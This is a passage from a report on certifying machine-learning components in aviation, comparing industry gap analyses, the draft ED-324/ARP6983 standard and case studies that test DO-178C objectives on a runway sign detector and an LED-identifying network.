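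EASA also handles early applications individually through special conditions, so its approach differs from the FAA's in emphasis. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first exclude machine-learning items at Levels A and B. That limit could allow Daedalean's advisory landing system but would rule out the version without a pilot.

### Certification status in 2026

Neither Daedalean's landing system nor PilotEye, the traffic detector for which Avidyne sought approval in 2021, appears to have been certified by December 2026, but the only evidence is that no certification has been announced. Daedalean describes the FAA study on its website as "pre-work" for certifying neural networks in the United States. Daedalean's certification effort covered only the software, according to the Royal Aeronautical Society's *Pushing the Envelope* (2022), so the hardware would still have to be addressed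 if the software were approved.

In September 2026, EASA and the FAA certified Garmin's Safety Autoland, an automatic landing system, for the Pilatus PC-12 PRO, a single-engine turboprop (AirPro News, *EASA and FAA Certify Safety Autoland for Pilatus PC-12 PRO*, 2026). Garmin's system is a separate product, and its approval does not show whether learning assurance is enough for a network that finds runways in camera images.

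## Industry committee reviews of aviation standards

An issue paper settles how one applicant will satisfy the FAA. Manufacturers sell the same aircraft worldwide, so they would rather follow a single document that both the FAA and EASA accept, such as DO-178C. In 2019 EUROCAE and SAE International, the engineering standards body that publishes ARP4754A, set up a joint committee to write one for machine learning. The committee is called WG-114 at EUROCAE and G-34 at SAE. Its members reviewed the existing standards before drafting the new one. Two other industry groups, one American and one French, studied the same problem at about the same time.

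### The Statement of Concerns

SAE International published the committee's review, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), on 30 April 2021. The 61-page information report, better known as the Statement of Concerns, compares the standards for safety-critical systems, in aircraft and on the ground, with a typical way of developing an ML component. According to AIN (2021), it also surveys AI techniques, describes possible uses in aviation, and sets out a staged plan for a new standard.

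The review covered every level of development:

| Level | Standard | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft and systems | ARP4754 / ED-79 | System development |
| Aircraft and systems | ARP4761 / ED-135 | Safety assessment |
| Airborne software | DO-178C / ED-12C | Software development |
| Airborne hardware | DO-254 / ED-80 | Electronic hardware |
| Ground software | DO-278A / ED-109A | Communication, navigation, surveillance and air traffic management |
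| Ground software | ED-153 | Safety of software for air navigation services |

It also took in the documents that accompany DO-178C, on tools, model-based development, object-oriented programming and formal methods.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that none of the six standards in the table can deal with specifications that consist of data, with probabilistic design techniques, or with the uncertainty that these introduce. Warwick, in *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*, summarises the overall conclusion that the existing standards are inadequate and the industry will have to develop new means of compliance.

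The committee's detailed reasoning is not freely available. EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems Statement of concerns* (2021), the European edition, costs non-members 110 euros. The committee's public summaries give conclusions for whole standards, but do not separately assess individual objectives or the documents that accompany DO-178C.

According to EUROCAE, the gap analysis was meant to find out how and why developers cannot rely on the existing standards. This description presupposes that the standards are inadequate. The committee also had little reason to conclude that a new standard was unnecessary, because it was formed to write one. SAE describes the task more neutrally, as assessing whether the standards are compatible with ML.

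Bezzecchi and colleagues list six concerns from the Statement:

| Concern | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Current development assurance | The standards do not address data-driven specifications or probabilistic design |
| Data-driven development | Capturing requirements, tracing them and describing the design all become harder |
| Sufficiency of training data | Gaps in the data can lead to unintended behaviour |
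| Unintended behaviour | Conventional checks are less likely to predict or detect it |
| Explainability | Designers and users may be unable to interpret or justify what the system does |
| Integration with conventional systems | Safety analysis, monitoring and logging must allow for uncertain outputs |

These concerns overlap, since the top row largely summarises the others. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by committee members to the FAA, reduces the gap to three contrasts. Engineers now start from data instead of knowledge. They used to design software for other people to read, whereas people cannot directly understand a trained model. Engineers also cannot directly trace what a machine has learned, the way they could trace source code to a function. The committee's diagnosis therefore matches the one Salay and colleagues made for cars: developers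 lack both a full specification and a readable implementation.

The concern about training data differs from the others because DO-178C contains no objective on whether data are representative. An analyst checking the standard objective by objective would therefore have nothing to mark as failed, even if a developer had trained the network only on images from a single airport. A finding that a standard is "not adequate" can mean that a network cannot meet the standard's objectives, that necessary objectives are missing, or both. The public summaries do not separate these cases, so they cannot be converted into the four verdicts used for individual items.

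### AFE 87 and runtime monitors

The Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute (AVSI), a research consortium run from Texas A&M, had completed its own study a year earlier. *AFE 87* (Redman, Ward and Carrico, 2020) lists 47 contributors. Seven were from the FAA, two were from NASA, and the rest were from AVSI, Airbus, Boeing, Collins Aerospace, Embraer, GE Aviation, Honeywell, Saab and Thales.

The AVSI team started from the premise that ARP4754A, DO-178C and DO-254 require explicitly specified behaviour and traceability down to the design. It then carried out three tasks rather than organising its work around the standards.

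The team first searched the literature and found much work on AI but little on assuring its safety. Most of the relevant work concerned neural networks, so the team concentrated on those. It then drew up a development process in which engineers manage the data carefully and check the system at every stage. The report covers machine learning as a design aid, models with fixed parameters, and models that developers update in service. The team expected the first uses in commercial aviation to involve only systems that do not learn after entering service.

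AFE 87 differs from the Statement most clearly in its third task, on runtime assurance. The Statement was meant to prepare a new means of compliance, while the AVSI team also examined whether a monitor could limit the harm a network does. The team concluded that a monitor could keep a system adequately safe if it detected and intercepted out-of-bounds behaviour quickly enough.

If a faulty network rolls an aircraft at 20 degrees a second, and the monitor and backup controller need 1.5 seconds to take over, the aircraft will have rolled 30 degrees by then. Pilots may be able to recover easily from this at cruising height, but not when the aircraft is just above a runway. The condition about speed therefore depends on the phase of flight as well as the monitor.

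Cima and colleagues later objected that a monitor for missed aircraft would be as complex as the detector it monitored. The AVSI conclusion applies only where a monitor can recognise bad behaviour, so their objection does not refute it. Engineers can set a limit on roll rate, but they have no comparable limit that shows when a detector has missed an aircraft.

### The DEEL white paper

DEEL (Dependable and Explainable Learning) is a French and Canadian research programme. Its certification group met at IRT Saint Exupéry, a research institute in Toulouse. The group included aerospace companies such as Airbus, Safran and Thales, as well as the railway operator SNCF, the carmaker Renault, the car supplier Continental and France's defence procurement agency. An EASA official reviewed the text, but EASA was not among the contributors.

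*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021) argues that the objectives of DO-178C, ISO 26262 and the railway software standard EN 50128 are insufficient because none of them covers collecting data or training a model. It therefore lists eight properties an ML system would need before anyone could certify it: auditability, data quality, explainability, maintainability, resilience, robustness, specifiability and verifiability. It describes these as necessary but not sufficient, and acknowledges that it is difficult to prove any such list complete.

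The white paper and the committee's later standard both cover only offline supervised learning, but only the white paper considers systems at every level of criticality.

#### Three ways to find the difficulties

The group first went through a typical development process and asked where a designer's choices could introduce a fault. A designer might, for example, set all the initial weights to zero. The group had hoped to trace each fault to its effect on system safety, but training is too complex and opaque to allow this, so the analysis stopped at the effect on the eight properties. Holloway and Graydon had found a similar missing link between DO-178C's objectives and safety.

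The group also looked for precedents among certified technologies that resemble machine learning. A Kalman filter, like a trained model, produces statistical estimates and depends heavily on empirical data, so checking its code is not enough. Regulators can still accept such filters for aircraft positioning because a separate standard, DO-229, specifies the tests in detail and engineers understand the sources of error. To copy this approach, the industry would need a separate standard for each ML function.

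Commercial processors are another imperfect precedent. They are too complex for an aircraft maker to inspect fully, so confidence in them rests partly on long and widespread use. A network trained for one task on one aircraft has no such record. A processor also has a precisely defined set of instructions, whereas nobody can list all the images a camera might send to a network.

Finally, the group took the opposite approach and started from techniques that already have useful properties. A trained decision tree makes its decisions in a visible sequence, so developers can use that sequence as low-level requirements for the software. For neural networks, a method called Reluplex can prove some properties over a whole range of inputs. Researchers applied it to a version of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, in which a network of about 3 megabytes replaced tables of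 about 2 gigabytes. They proved, for instance, that the network would not advise unnecessary turns. Such proofs work only for properties that engineers can state in terms of linear combinations of variables, so they cannot cover a requirement such as "detect the runway".

These precedents and exceptions make the white paper more useful to a developer than a general finding that the standards fall short, because they identify smaller problems for which the developer may already be able to produce adequate evidence.

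#### Random errors and acceptable risk

Six of the eight properties are also on the group's list of seven main challenges. The remaining challenge is probabilistic assessment, or how to relate a model's error rate to an aircraft's safety targets.

ISO 26262 distinguishes random errors, which follow a probability distribution, from systematic errors, which have a definite cause in the design. It covers only systematic errors for software. Delseny and colleagues argue that ML models are subject to both, and conclude that current software standards do not apply to ML software.

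That conclusion is too strong for a fixed model, which makes the same mistakes whenever it receives the same inputs. Chance mainly affects which inputs the aircraft encounters, as it does with an ordinary program that has a bug. The important difference is that developers of a model expect some errors to remain. This is a good reason to add statistical requirements to a software standard, but not to discard the standard.

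The committee's documents are inconsistent on this point. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the page setting out the committee's task, describes AI systems as "fundamentally non-deterministic". In the 2025 presentation, committee members instead treated a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. The presentation also describes safety in terms of performance thresholds. If a requirement allows a network to miss 5 percent of runways under stated conditions, a network that misses 4 percent is correct in this sense.

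Delseny and colleagues also explain when a more rigorous process would help. They compare the risk from a model's errors with the risk that is acceptable for the system. The rates below illustrate their three cases for a system that may fail dangerously once in 100,000 hours:

| Dangerous errors from the model | What developers should do |
|---|---|
| One in 100 hours, far above the limit | Add an independent safeguard, because following the standards more strictly will not close the gap |
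| One in 100,000 hours, about equal to the limit | Follow the standards and count model errors together with engineering faults |
| One in 10 million hours, far below the limit | Apply the existing standards, because engineering faults dominate |

In the top row, the safeguard must catch at least 999 of every 1,000 dangerous errors. Documenting how the team trained the model, however thoroughly, will not provide that reduction, so a standard that increases only the rigour of development would not make such a system acceptable. Determining which row applies is difficult because developers must first estimate how often a wrong output becomes dangerous.

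### How committees reach agreement

EUROCAE has about 500 member organisations and only 12 staff, so outside experts write its documents. According to EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), these experts work in groups under a Technical Advisory Committee, and a Council elected by the members approves publication. EUROCAE lists consensus among its values. SAE holds its own ballot on drafts.

A joint document has to pass through both organisations. SAE's first ballot on the machine-learning standard ended on 7 April 2025, after which the committee had about 1,800 comments to address. EUROCAE opened its consultation on 1 August. According to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025), non-members could register to read the draft and comment until mid-September.

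The consensus process favours wording that most participants can accept. When they cannot agree, they can narrow the scope of the document. The committee has not agreed on guidance for Levels A and B, so its guidance is limited to Levels C and D, which Bezzecchi and colleagues describe as an outcome of consensus. This limit does not show whether the evidence for the higher levels was weak or a few members objected.

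Consensus is good evidence that a standard is likely to be used. In a presentation on standards for AI, NASA (2024) argued that stakeholders must agree on the need for a standard, help develop it and then apply it. If too few kinds of stakeholder take part, uptake will suffer. When manufacturers admit that their products do not fit the existing rules, that also carries some weight, because the admission makes approval harder for them. But established manufacturers may benefit from demanding rules that a start-up cannot afford to meet, so their admission may be partly commercially motivated.

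The three groups' agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because their membership overlapped. David Redman of AVSI, a lead author of AFE 87, is now the document editor of the joint committee, and the committee's secretary, Radoslaw Zakrzewski, also contributed to AFE 87. Jean-Claude Laperche of Airbus contributed to AFE 87 and reviewed the DEEL white paper, and Delseny and colleagues mention that some of their members belonged to AVSI projects and to WG-114. The three groups' conclusions also rest largely on analysis and expert judgement. Finding out which DO-178C objectives a developer can meet in practice requires trying them on a working system, as the developers of the runway sign classifier did.

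Committee members have tried to measure how far such documents agree. *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval* (Kaakai, Dmitriev and colleagues, 2022) compared seven of them, including AFE 87, the DEEL white paper and EASA's concept paper, with the objectives in the committee's own draft. Only three covered more than half of the draft's objectives, which shows that the documents differ considerably in scope. The comparison does not show whether the draft is complete, because an objective missing from the draft would not lower any document's score.

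### The joint standard ED-324/ARP6983

EUROCAE will publish the new standard as ED-324 and SAE as ARP6983. The draft presented in August 2025 covers only models trained by offline supervised learning, which do not adapt in service. It applies to crewed and uncrewed aircraft and to ground equipment for air traffic management. Developers cannot use it if the hazard assessment assigns the ML function a level above C, or above the corresponding levels for ground systems. For aircraft, this matches EASA's initial exclusion of Levels A and B. The draft also excludes information security and human factors.

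#### The division of work with DO-178C

The draft introduces the ML constituent, a group of one or more models and the data processing they need to run. In the landing system, the constituent might include the network that estimates the runway's shape and the code that shrinks each image before the network receives it. Developers assure the constituent as a single unit. It may contain several pieces of software and hardware or form part of one piece.

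The constituent sits between the standards for whole systems and those for individual software and hardware items:

| Work | Guidance |
|---|---|
| System requirements and safety assessment | ARP4754B and ARP4761A, with added considerations for ML |
| Requirements for the constituent, data, training and checks on the trained model | ED-324/ARP6983 |
| Software that implements the model | DO-178C, unchanged |
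| Electronic hardware that implements the model | DO-254, unchanged |
| Comparison of the implemented model with the trained one | Assessment after integration, in the whole software or system |

Developers have to make the comparison in the last row after integration because the model may be split across several items. For example, a specialised chip might run most of a network and a processor the rest. Each may meet its own requirements for numerical accuracy, but their small rounding errors could combine to change the network's answer, which tests of either one alone would not reveal.

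The arrangement settles whether developers must justify the weights under DO-178C, a question the EASA–Daedalean reports left open. The learning process produces the trained model, which the software team must then implement faithfully. The team can trace its code to a description of the model without explaining what each weight is for. Nobody has linked the weights to the aircraft's requirements. Under the standard, developers would instead justify the model as a whole, with evidence about its data, training and performance.

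#### How far the draft answers the concerns

The draft addresses the concerns about data most directly. It sets out how to define data quality, collect and prepare examples, and divide them into training, validation and test sets. Developers must also verify the data sets against their requirements. This check is meaningful only if the requirements do not come from the data themselves. If the training data were the whole specification, any behaviour learned from them would be correct by definition, so no data set could be found wrong.

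Unintended behaviour is harder to resolve. To address it, the committee relies on a controlled process, system-level requirements and the exclusion of the most critical functions. Until applicants use the standard on real products, nobody can properly test whether these measures are enough or whether the FAA is right to object to the emphasis on process.

The draft only partly addresses the concern about explainability because it leaves out human factors. EASA expects developers to explain a model to assessors and to give pilots or controllers explanations they can use. An applicant in Europe would therefore need more than ED-324 to satisfy EASA on this point.

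For integration, the draft adds guidance on how to interpret ML performance in an ordinary safety assessment. It treats graphics processors and other supporting hardware as subject to random failure, like conventional equipment. The draft does not provide the technical information that Daedalean could not get from chip makers, so DO-254 and the related guidance may still prevent approval.

EASA has set conditions for recognising the standard, which must keep covering both aircraft and air traffic management, span the whole development of a model, and reflect a wide range of industry practice. EASA has also worried that the standard would arrive too late to support the agency's rulemaking.

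#### Publication status in late 2026

That worry was justified. In 2021 the committee hoped to publish by mid-2023. By mid-2025, EUROCAE was aiming for the end of that year, while the August presentation listed a target of June 2026, with a second SAE ballot planned for March. In late October 2026, EUROCAE still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. EASA had published its first regulatory proposal in November 2025 without a finished industry standard to refer to.

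The title has also changed since August 2025, when EUROCAE called the draft a "Process Standard for Development and Certification Approval". The current title refers to "Development and Assurance considerations", which sounds less binding. DO-178C has a similar title, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*, and regulators still made it a standard route to approval by accepting it as a means of compliance. ED-324 will need the same acceptance.

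EUROCAE plans separate reports on human factors and information security by the end of 2026, and on use cases and supporting information by June 2027. A further report, also due in June 2027, will examine reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and include a gap analysis of ED-324. EASA has already proposed a third edition of its concept paper that covers reinforcement learning.

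## Checking DO-178C objectives on a runway sign classifier

While the joint committee was drafting ED-324, Konstantin Dmitriev and Florian Holzapfel of the Technical University of Munich and Johann Schumann of NASA's Ames Research Center studied how far a developer could get with the standards already in force. In 2021 they analyzed the Level D objectives of DO-178C on paper. They then built a neural network to try the objectives on, and later extended the work to Level C. Their papers come closest to a complete DO-178C analysis of a working network.

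### The sign detector and its data

Signs with a red background give pilots mandatory instructions as they taxi, and signs with a yellow background give information. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, describe a network that finds both kinds in images from a forward-facing camera. The network is a version of YOLOv2, a compact published design for detecting objects. It takes a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels and returns the class of each sign and a box around it. Ordinary text-recognition software then reads the sign. The researchers built and tested only the network, which they imagined in three roles:

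| Role | Use of a detected sign | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Flight bag | Reads the sign out to the pilot, who remains in full control | D |
| Safety monitor | Warns of signs such as "do not enter", then brakes if the pilot does not react | C |
| Autonomy | Helps steer an aircraft without a pilot on the ground | B or A |

The team found no public collection of airport sign images, so they made one with the flight simulator FlightGear. A script moved a virtual camera around the signs at four American airports, saved the images, and calculated each sign's correct bounding box from its known position. The final set had 500 images, with 275 for training, 75 for validation and 150 for testing. The team also labelled about 50 frames by hand from cockpit videos on YouTube.

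### One requirement from system level to test result

The accuracy requirement passes through every stage of the project:

1. **System requirement.** The system must detect signs and identify their content with a precision of at least 95 percent.
2. **Network requirement.** The network's average detection precision must exceed 95 percent. The team defines this as the number of correct detections divided by the number of signs present.
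3. **Test criterion.** A detection is correct if the class is right and the box overlaps the true box by more than 50 percent.
4. **Tests.** The team ran the network on the synthetic test images and then on the real ones. It sorted the test images into folders named after the requirements, and reviewers confirmed that every requirement had tests.
5. **Result.** Precision on the combined test images exceeded 99 percent.

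The documents link to one another without gaps, but the test result does not show that the system meets its requirement. The system must read signs as well as find them, and nobody tested the software that reads the text. If the network finds 95 percent of signs and the text software reads 95 percent of those correctly, the system succeeds on only about 90 percent.

The definition in step 2 is also unusual. Machine-learning researchers call this ratio recall, and false alarms do not lower it. A network that found every sign and also reported a hundred that were not there would score 100 percent. The team's separate robustness tests partly cover this gap because they include objects that carry text but are not signs.

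Fifty real images are too few to demonstrate a 95 percent success rate. Even a perfect score on 50 independent images would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the true rate is above 94.2 percent. Demonstrating a 95 percent rate at the same confidence takes 59 successes with no failures.

There are more synthetic images, but they are less independent. The team shuffled them before dividing them, so the test set could contain signs that also appeared in the training set from a slightly different position. When the first test results were worse than the validation results, the team examined the failures, corrected faulty labels, added training images and tested again until the network passed. Repeating a test after fixing a bug is harmless in conventional software, but each such round fits a trained model more closely to the test set, and no DO-178C objective prevents this.

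The requirement on distance has a larger flaw. The system must recognise a sign less than 75 metres away and cover 20 degrees to each side, while the network must recognise a sign between 10 and 30 pixels high. With that field of view spread over 128 pixels, a sign one metre tall would be only about 2 pixels high at 75 metres, and would not reach 10 pixels until the aircraft was within 18 metres. The network could therefore meet its requirement while the system missed signs over most of the required distance. The team chose the system-level numbers arbitrarily, to illustrate the method, so the mismatch does no harm here. On a real project, developers would rely on the DO-178C objective that high-level requirements comply with system requirements to catch such a mismatch.

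### Why Level D is within reach

*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* assigns each part of an ML project to a layer of DO-178C. Training happens at the system level, before software development begins. The software team then receives the trained network as a design it can code from directly. DO-331, the supplement to DO-178C on model-based development, allows this arrangement for conventional models. The network thus takes the place of the low-level requirements, and the written requirements that guided its training serve as both system requirements and high-level software requirements.

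This assignment matters because Level D has no objectives for low-level requirements or source code, so developers do not have to trace the weights to particular functions. Thirteen of the 26 Level D objectives concern development and verification:

| DO-178C table | Level D objectives | The team's answer |
|---|---|---|
| A-2, development | Develop high-level requirements; report derived ones to the safety process; develop an architecture; produce and load the program | Write the requirements as usual and treat the network as a single part |
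| A-3, requirements | They comply with system requirements, are accurate and consistent, and are traceable | Review them for accuracy; the other two objectives hold implicitly |
| A-4 and A-5, design and code | Confirm partitioning; show that parameter files are correct and complete | Exclude both |
| A-6, testing | The program complies with its requirements, is robust and suits the target computer | Test with normal and abnormal inputs, and on the target computer |
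| A-7, review of testing | Tests cover the high-level requirements | Confirm that each requirement has tests |

The other 13 objectives concern planning, configuration management, quality assurance and contact with the certification authority, and the team found that they depend little on the technology.

The argument is mostly sound. Level D treats an ordinary program largely as a black box too, so an unreadable network is at no special disadvantage. The weakest entries are the two objectives that hold "implicitly". They would hold if one document served as both system and software requirements, because there would be nothing to compare. But the team in the case study wrote two sets of requirements, and the mismatch over distance is between them.

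DO-178C uses the term "parameter data item" for a file that changes how software behaves without changing the program, such as a configuration table. A file of weights fits this description well, but classifying it this way would require the developer to verify all the behaviour that results from it, which the 2021 analysis describes as impossible for a large network. The team avoids this problem by excluding parameter files and treating the weights as part of the design, so its conclusion on Level D depends on a classification that a regulator could reject.

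Unlike the paper analysis, the case study counts the training images as part of the high-level requirements, so reviewers had to check them for accuracy, consistency and agreement with the written requirements. This makes Level D more meaningful for a trained model, because a wrong label becomes an error in a requirement.

The team did not carry out every objective. It ran the tests on an ordinary PC and excluded software architecture, program loading and testing on the target computer because ML does not affect them. The project also had no formal safety assessment. Schumann's slides for the joint committee, *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications*, therefore describe the Level D objectives as "satisfied or justified".

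The 2021 analysis reached the same conclusion for hardware and whole systems. At Level D, DO-254 does not require developers to trace low-level requirements, and the existing guidance on graphics processors adds no objectives. ARP4754A's goals do not refer to the technology inside a component. Most of Daedalean's obstacles with graphics processors would therefore matter less for the flight-bag version of the sign detector, although the analysis notes that multi-core chips remain difficult to certify.

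### The step to Level C

The version that can brake the aircraft needs Level C, which adds 36 objectives. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Towards Design Assurance Level C for Machine-Learning Airborne Applications*, proposed combining a redundant architecture with verification methods designed for ML. *Runway Sign Classifier* applies the proposal. Its compliance table covers 20 of the 36 added objectives and three from DO-331:

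| Outcome | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Met directly | 14 | Low-level requirements exist, are accurate and comply with the high-level ones |
| Met for the model only | 4 | The executable program complies with the low-level requirements |
| Justified by the architecture | 4 | Low-level requirements are traceable; tests cover them; tests cover every statement |
| Left to conventional methods | 1 | Tests cover the exchange of data and control between software parts |

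The team's own summary counts five objectives as justified by the architecture, but its table gives that justification for only four.

The analysis leaves out the objectives on source code, planning and quality assurance. Leaving out source code review is defensible if the network is treated as the low-level requirements, because the code then only has to carry out the network's arithmetic. It is harder to establish that the network itself is correct, which falls under DO-178C's objectives for low-level requirements.

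For most of the 14 objectives in the top row, the evidence comes from peer reviews and tests of the trained networks. In 2021 the team wrote that human reviewers could not verify the accuracy and consistency of an incomprehensible model, and that testing could "assist" with some of the objectives. By 2023 it counted test results as enough. DO-331 partly supports this because it lets developers verify a conventional model by simulation. But engineers can also read a conventional model, so simulation is not their only evidence.

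The team treated statement coverage as unsatisfiable in purpose, although a single test image would satisfy it as written, and looked for other evidence.

#### Two networks and a monitor

That other evidence is a second network, built to differ from the first:

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Design | YOLOv2, built on a 19-layer network | Faster R-CNN, built on a 50-layer network |
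| Method | Finds and classifies signs in one stage | Proposes likely regions, then classifies them |
| Software | MATLAB | Python |
| Source of images | FlightGear | X-Plane, another flight simulator |
| Precision in tests | Above 99% | 100% |

Different people developed the two networks. A monitor written as ordinary software compares their outputs and passes on the first network's output only if both networks detect the same class of sign in roughly the same place. Otherwise it marks the output as invalid. Because the monitor guards against the failure of either network, the team assigns each network Level D while the whole system stays at Level C. At Level D, the objectives on low-level requirements no longer apply to either network.

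To compare positions, the monitor divides the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover. The result is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. The team set a lenient minimum of 0.32. If two boxes are the same size but one is shifted sideways from the other by half its width, they score one third, so the monitor would accept them.

The team chose this limit to keep the output available more than 95 percent of the time. The curve it fitted to the measured overlaps implies that the monitor would reject only about 2 percent of pairs because of their position. But the team does not report how many wrong answers the monitor would stop, which is what matters for safety.

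#### How independent the networks are

If two networks each err on 1 percent of images and their errors are independent, both will err on one image in 10,000. To show with 95 percent confidence that joint errors are that rare, testers would need about 30,000 images with no joint errors. The team had a few hundred images, and its networks, which scored 99 and 100 percent, made almost no errors to compare. The team therefore based its case for independence on the list of differences between the networks.

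The networks are still similar in that both learned from simulated images and the same data requirements cover both data sets. The requirements specify three airports, four kinds of weather, four times of day and distances of 10 to 16 metres. Anything they omit, such as a sign at 40 metres, is likely to be missing from both data sets.

The team used tags to link every image to the data requirements, so that a chart could show how many images covered each condition. This makes the requirements traceable to the data, but not to the weights. Together with three ranges each for distance, camera height and sideways offset, the conditions form 1,296 combinations. Even if the chart showed plenty of images for every condition, the 500 FlightGear images could cover at most 39 percent of these combinations.

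The monitor also protects better against misidentifying a sign than against missing one. If both networks miss a "do not enter" sign, their outputs match and the monitor raises no alert. If only one misses it, the monitor withholds the other network's correct answer, though the invalid output does indicate a problem. For a system meant to stop an aircraft from entering a runway, it might be safer to act when either network detects the sign and accept more false alarms.

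#### Tool qualification

The result hardly depended on tool qualification. The software that links images to requirements is not a qualified tool, so reviewers checked samples of the links by hand. The team planned to qualify this software later to reduce the manual checking. For the training software, the team relied on testing the finished networks, as Cima and colleagues had also suggested.

### What blocks Levels B and A

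Dmitriev and colleagues left the autonomous version for future work. They named traceability, test coverage and the opacity of the network as the main obstacles, and listed several possible remedies. One is to measure coverage of neurons, but nobody has established which coverage measure would justify which level. Another is to generate large numbers of test scenarios by random sampling. A third is to record the range of each neuron's activity on normal inputs and raise an alarm when a new input produces activity outside that range. They thought this method would require combining many neurons and choosing the layers carefully.

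The redundant architecture does not make it easy to reach levels above C. It worked at Level C because it lowered the level required of each network by one, to Level D, where the difficult objectives do not apply. If the same reduction applied to a Level B system, each of its two networks would have to satisfy Level C. The developers would then have to meet the traceability and coverage objectives that the architecture had allowed them to avoid, as well as the stricter coverage and independence requirements of the higher levels.

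### How regulators might judge the argument

The same small group wrote the requirements, built the networks, designed the tests and judged compliance. No certification authority has ruled on the result. By November 2025, Dmitriev also worked as a certification engineer at MathWorks, the maker of MATLAB, and belonged to the committee drafting ARP6983, according to the Innovative Air Mobility Symposium's *Overcoming Challenges and Shaping the Future of Innovative Air Mobility* (2025). These roles give him relevant expertise but also an interest in showing that certification is possible.

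The abstract of a March 2022 talk to the committee, *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications Part II* (Schumann, 2022), presents the workflow but also states that no recognised means of compliance existed for ML, even at low criticality. Meeting every objective on the team's reading of DO-178C therefore does not provide an approved route to compliance.

The FAA's agreement with Collins Aerospace on a cruising-altitude network supports the conclusion that Level D is feasible, but it does not confirm that the existing standards are enough, because Collins and the FAA had to agree on a means of compliance for that one network. Researchers have continued to look for new methods at this level, as in *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025).

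The Level C route faces more resistance. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA does not allow a lower assurance level merely because an ML component is part of a larger system. Using two dissimilar networks with a monitor is a stronger reason for a reduction, so the policy may not rule it out. But if EASA refused the reduction, four objectives in the team's table would lose their justification.

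### Lamps, EASA's objectives and Overarching Properties

In *ML meets aerospace*, Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024) also doubt redundancy, pointing out that nobody has proved that two trained models stay independent or that a monitor can reliably tell which one has failed. Working at the University of Stuttgart, they assessed the entire aviation standards for safety, systems, software and hardware, then tried two newer approaches on their own system.

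Their review also identifies a problem in safety assessment. Engineers can write a target such as 98 percent accuracy into a requirement without changing the safety standard ARP4761A. But to include the model's failures in a fault tree, they need a failure rate per flight hour, and no accepted method produces one for a trained model.

Luettig and colleagues found a partial precedent in the rules for landing in poor visibility. An applicant may demonstrate performance at a 90 percent confidence level with at least 46 successful approaches, which corresponds to a success rate of about 95 percent if there are no failures. By the same arithmetic, correct results on 50 real images, with no errors, would have been enough for the sign detector's accuracy target if a regulator accepted the images as independent trials and accepted 90 percent confidence.

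#### The Stuttgart system

The system, called ADIMA, identifies devices plugged into a shared aircraft computer. It applies a series of currents, measures the voltages, and compares the resulting curve with those it has learned. In the prototype, the devices are LEDs of four colours. The function is Level D for cabin lighting but Level A for emergency lighting. The 1,600 training and validation curves come from only 80 LEDs, each measured 20 times.

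The system uses two small networks. A classifier predicts the colour, and an autoencoder detects unfamiliar devices by compressing each curve, trying to reconstruct it, and measuring the error. The classifier made no mistakes on the training and validation data, and was right 83 percent of the time on artificially aged LEDs. When the input came from a motor or an empty socket, it always output a colour, usually with full confidence.

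The autoencoder easily distinguished unknown devices from intact LEDs. Its typical error was 0.00006 for an intact LED and 0.1 for an unknown device, more than a thousand times as much. An aged LED produced an error of about 0.0001, less than twice that of an intact one, so the autoencoder mistook 14 percent of new LEDs for aged ones and 16.5 percent of aged LEDs for new ones. Luettig and colleagues accepted both rates, partly because the aged LEDs still worked.

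During the temperature tests, someone mistakenly used a different type of green LED whose curve resembled that of a blue one. The classifier labeled it blue, and the autoencoder did not flag it as unusual, because a detector of unfamiliar inputs cannot catch a new input that closely resembles a familiar one.

The networks fit into one megabyte on an existing avionics computer, which avoids certifying a graphics processor. Luettig and colleagues store the weights as parameter data items, a classification the Munich team had avoided. This approach may be manageable for networks with only a few neurons, but the two teams' different choices show that developers disagree on where weights belong in DO-178C.

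They also found DO-178C's rules on tools awkward for ML. The rules cover tools that could insert an error into the software, automate verification or fail to detect an error. A program that stores data sets may do none of these, yet the whole project depends on it. Developers can avoid qualifying it by checking its output, but checking thousands of data sets would require another tool, which would itself need qualification.

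#### Results under the newer approaches

Luettig and colleagues compared their development process with the objectives in EASA's 2024 concept paper and found 13 that it did not cover. Seven of these do not apply at Level D but do apply to the emergency lighting. The seven include two of the most important objectives, a numerical bound on performance with new data and a check that the data suit the operating conditions. The researchers had no reliable way to establish how much data would be enough for that check. They set aside the objectives on human factors, explainability and ethics because the crew never interacts with the system.

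They also noticed that the number of EASA objectives changes little between Levels D and A, unlike the number in DO-178C. The Munich team's argument for Level D depends on how many objectives DO-178C omits at that level. Under EASA's guidance, a developer of the same sign detector would still have to meet most of the data and learning objectives.

For the emergency lighting, the Stuttgart researchers also built an argument from the Overarching Properties of intent, correctness and innocuity. This let them choose evidence to suit the system, and it exposed several "defeaters", or unresolved reasons to doubt a claim. They could not show that they had listed every operating condition, considered every device someone might plug in, or found every source of unintended behaviour. They also had no measure of whether their test data were sufficient. In a later report for the FAA, Paul, Prince and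 colleagues applied the same three properties to an AI-assisted system that aligns an aircraft with a runway, and used safety assessments at several levels to look for failures specific to machine learning.

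## Where the analyses agree and disagree, objective by objective

The studies covered different standards, systems and levels of criticality, and most used their own scales. The table below translates their verdicts into the four common terms, which takes some judgement. Wilkinson and colleagues, for example, rated only whether learning in flight makes an objective harder to meet. The table omits the joint committee's Statement of Concerns because it gives no detailed information on individual objectives, as *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* points out.

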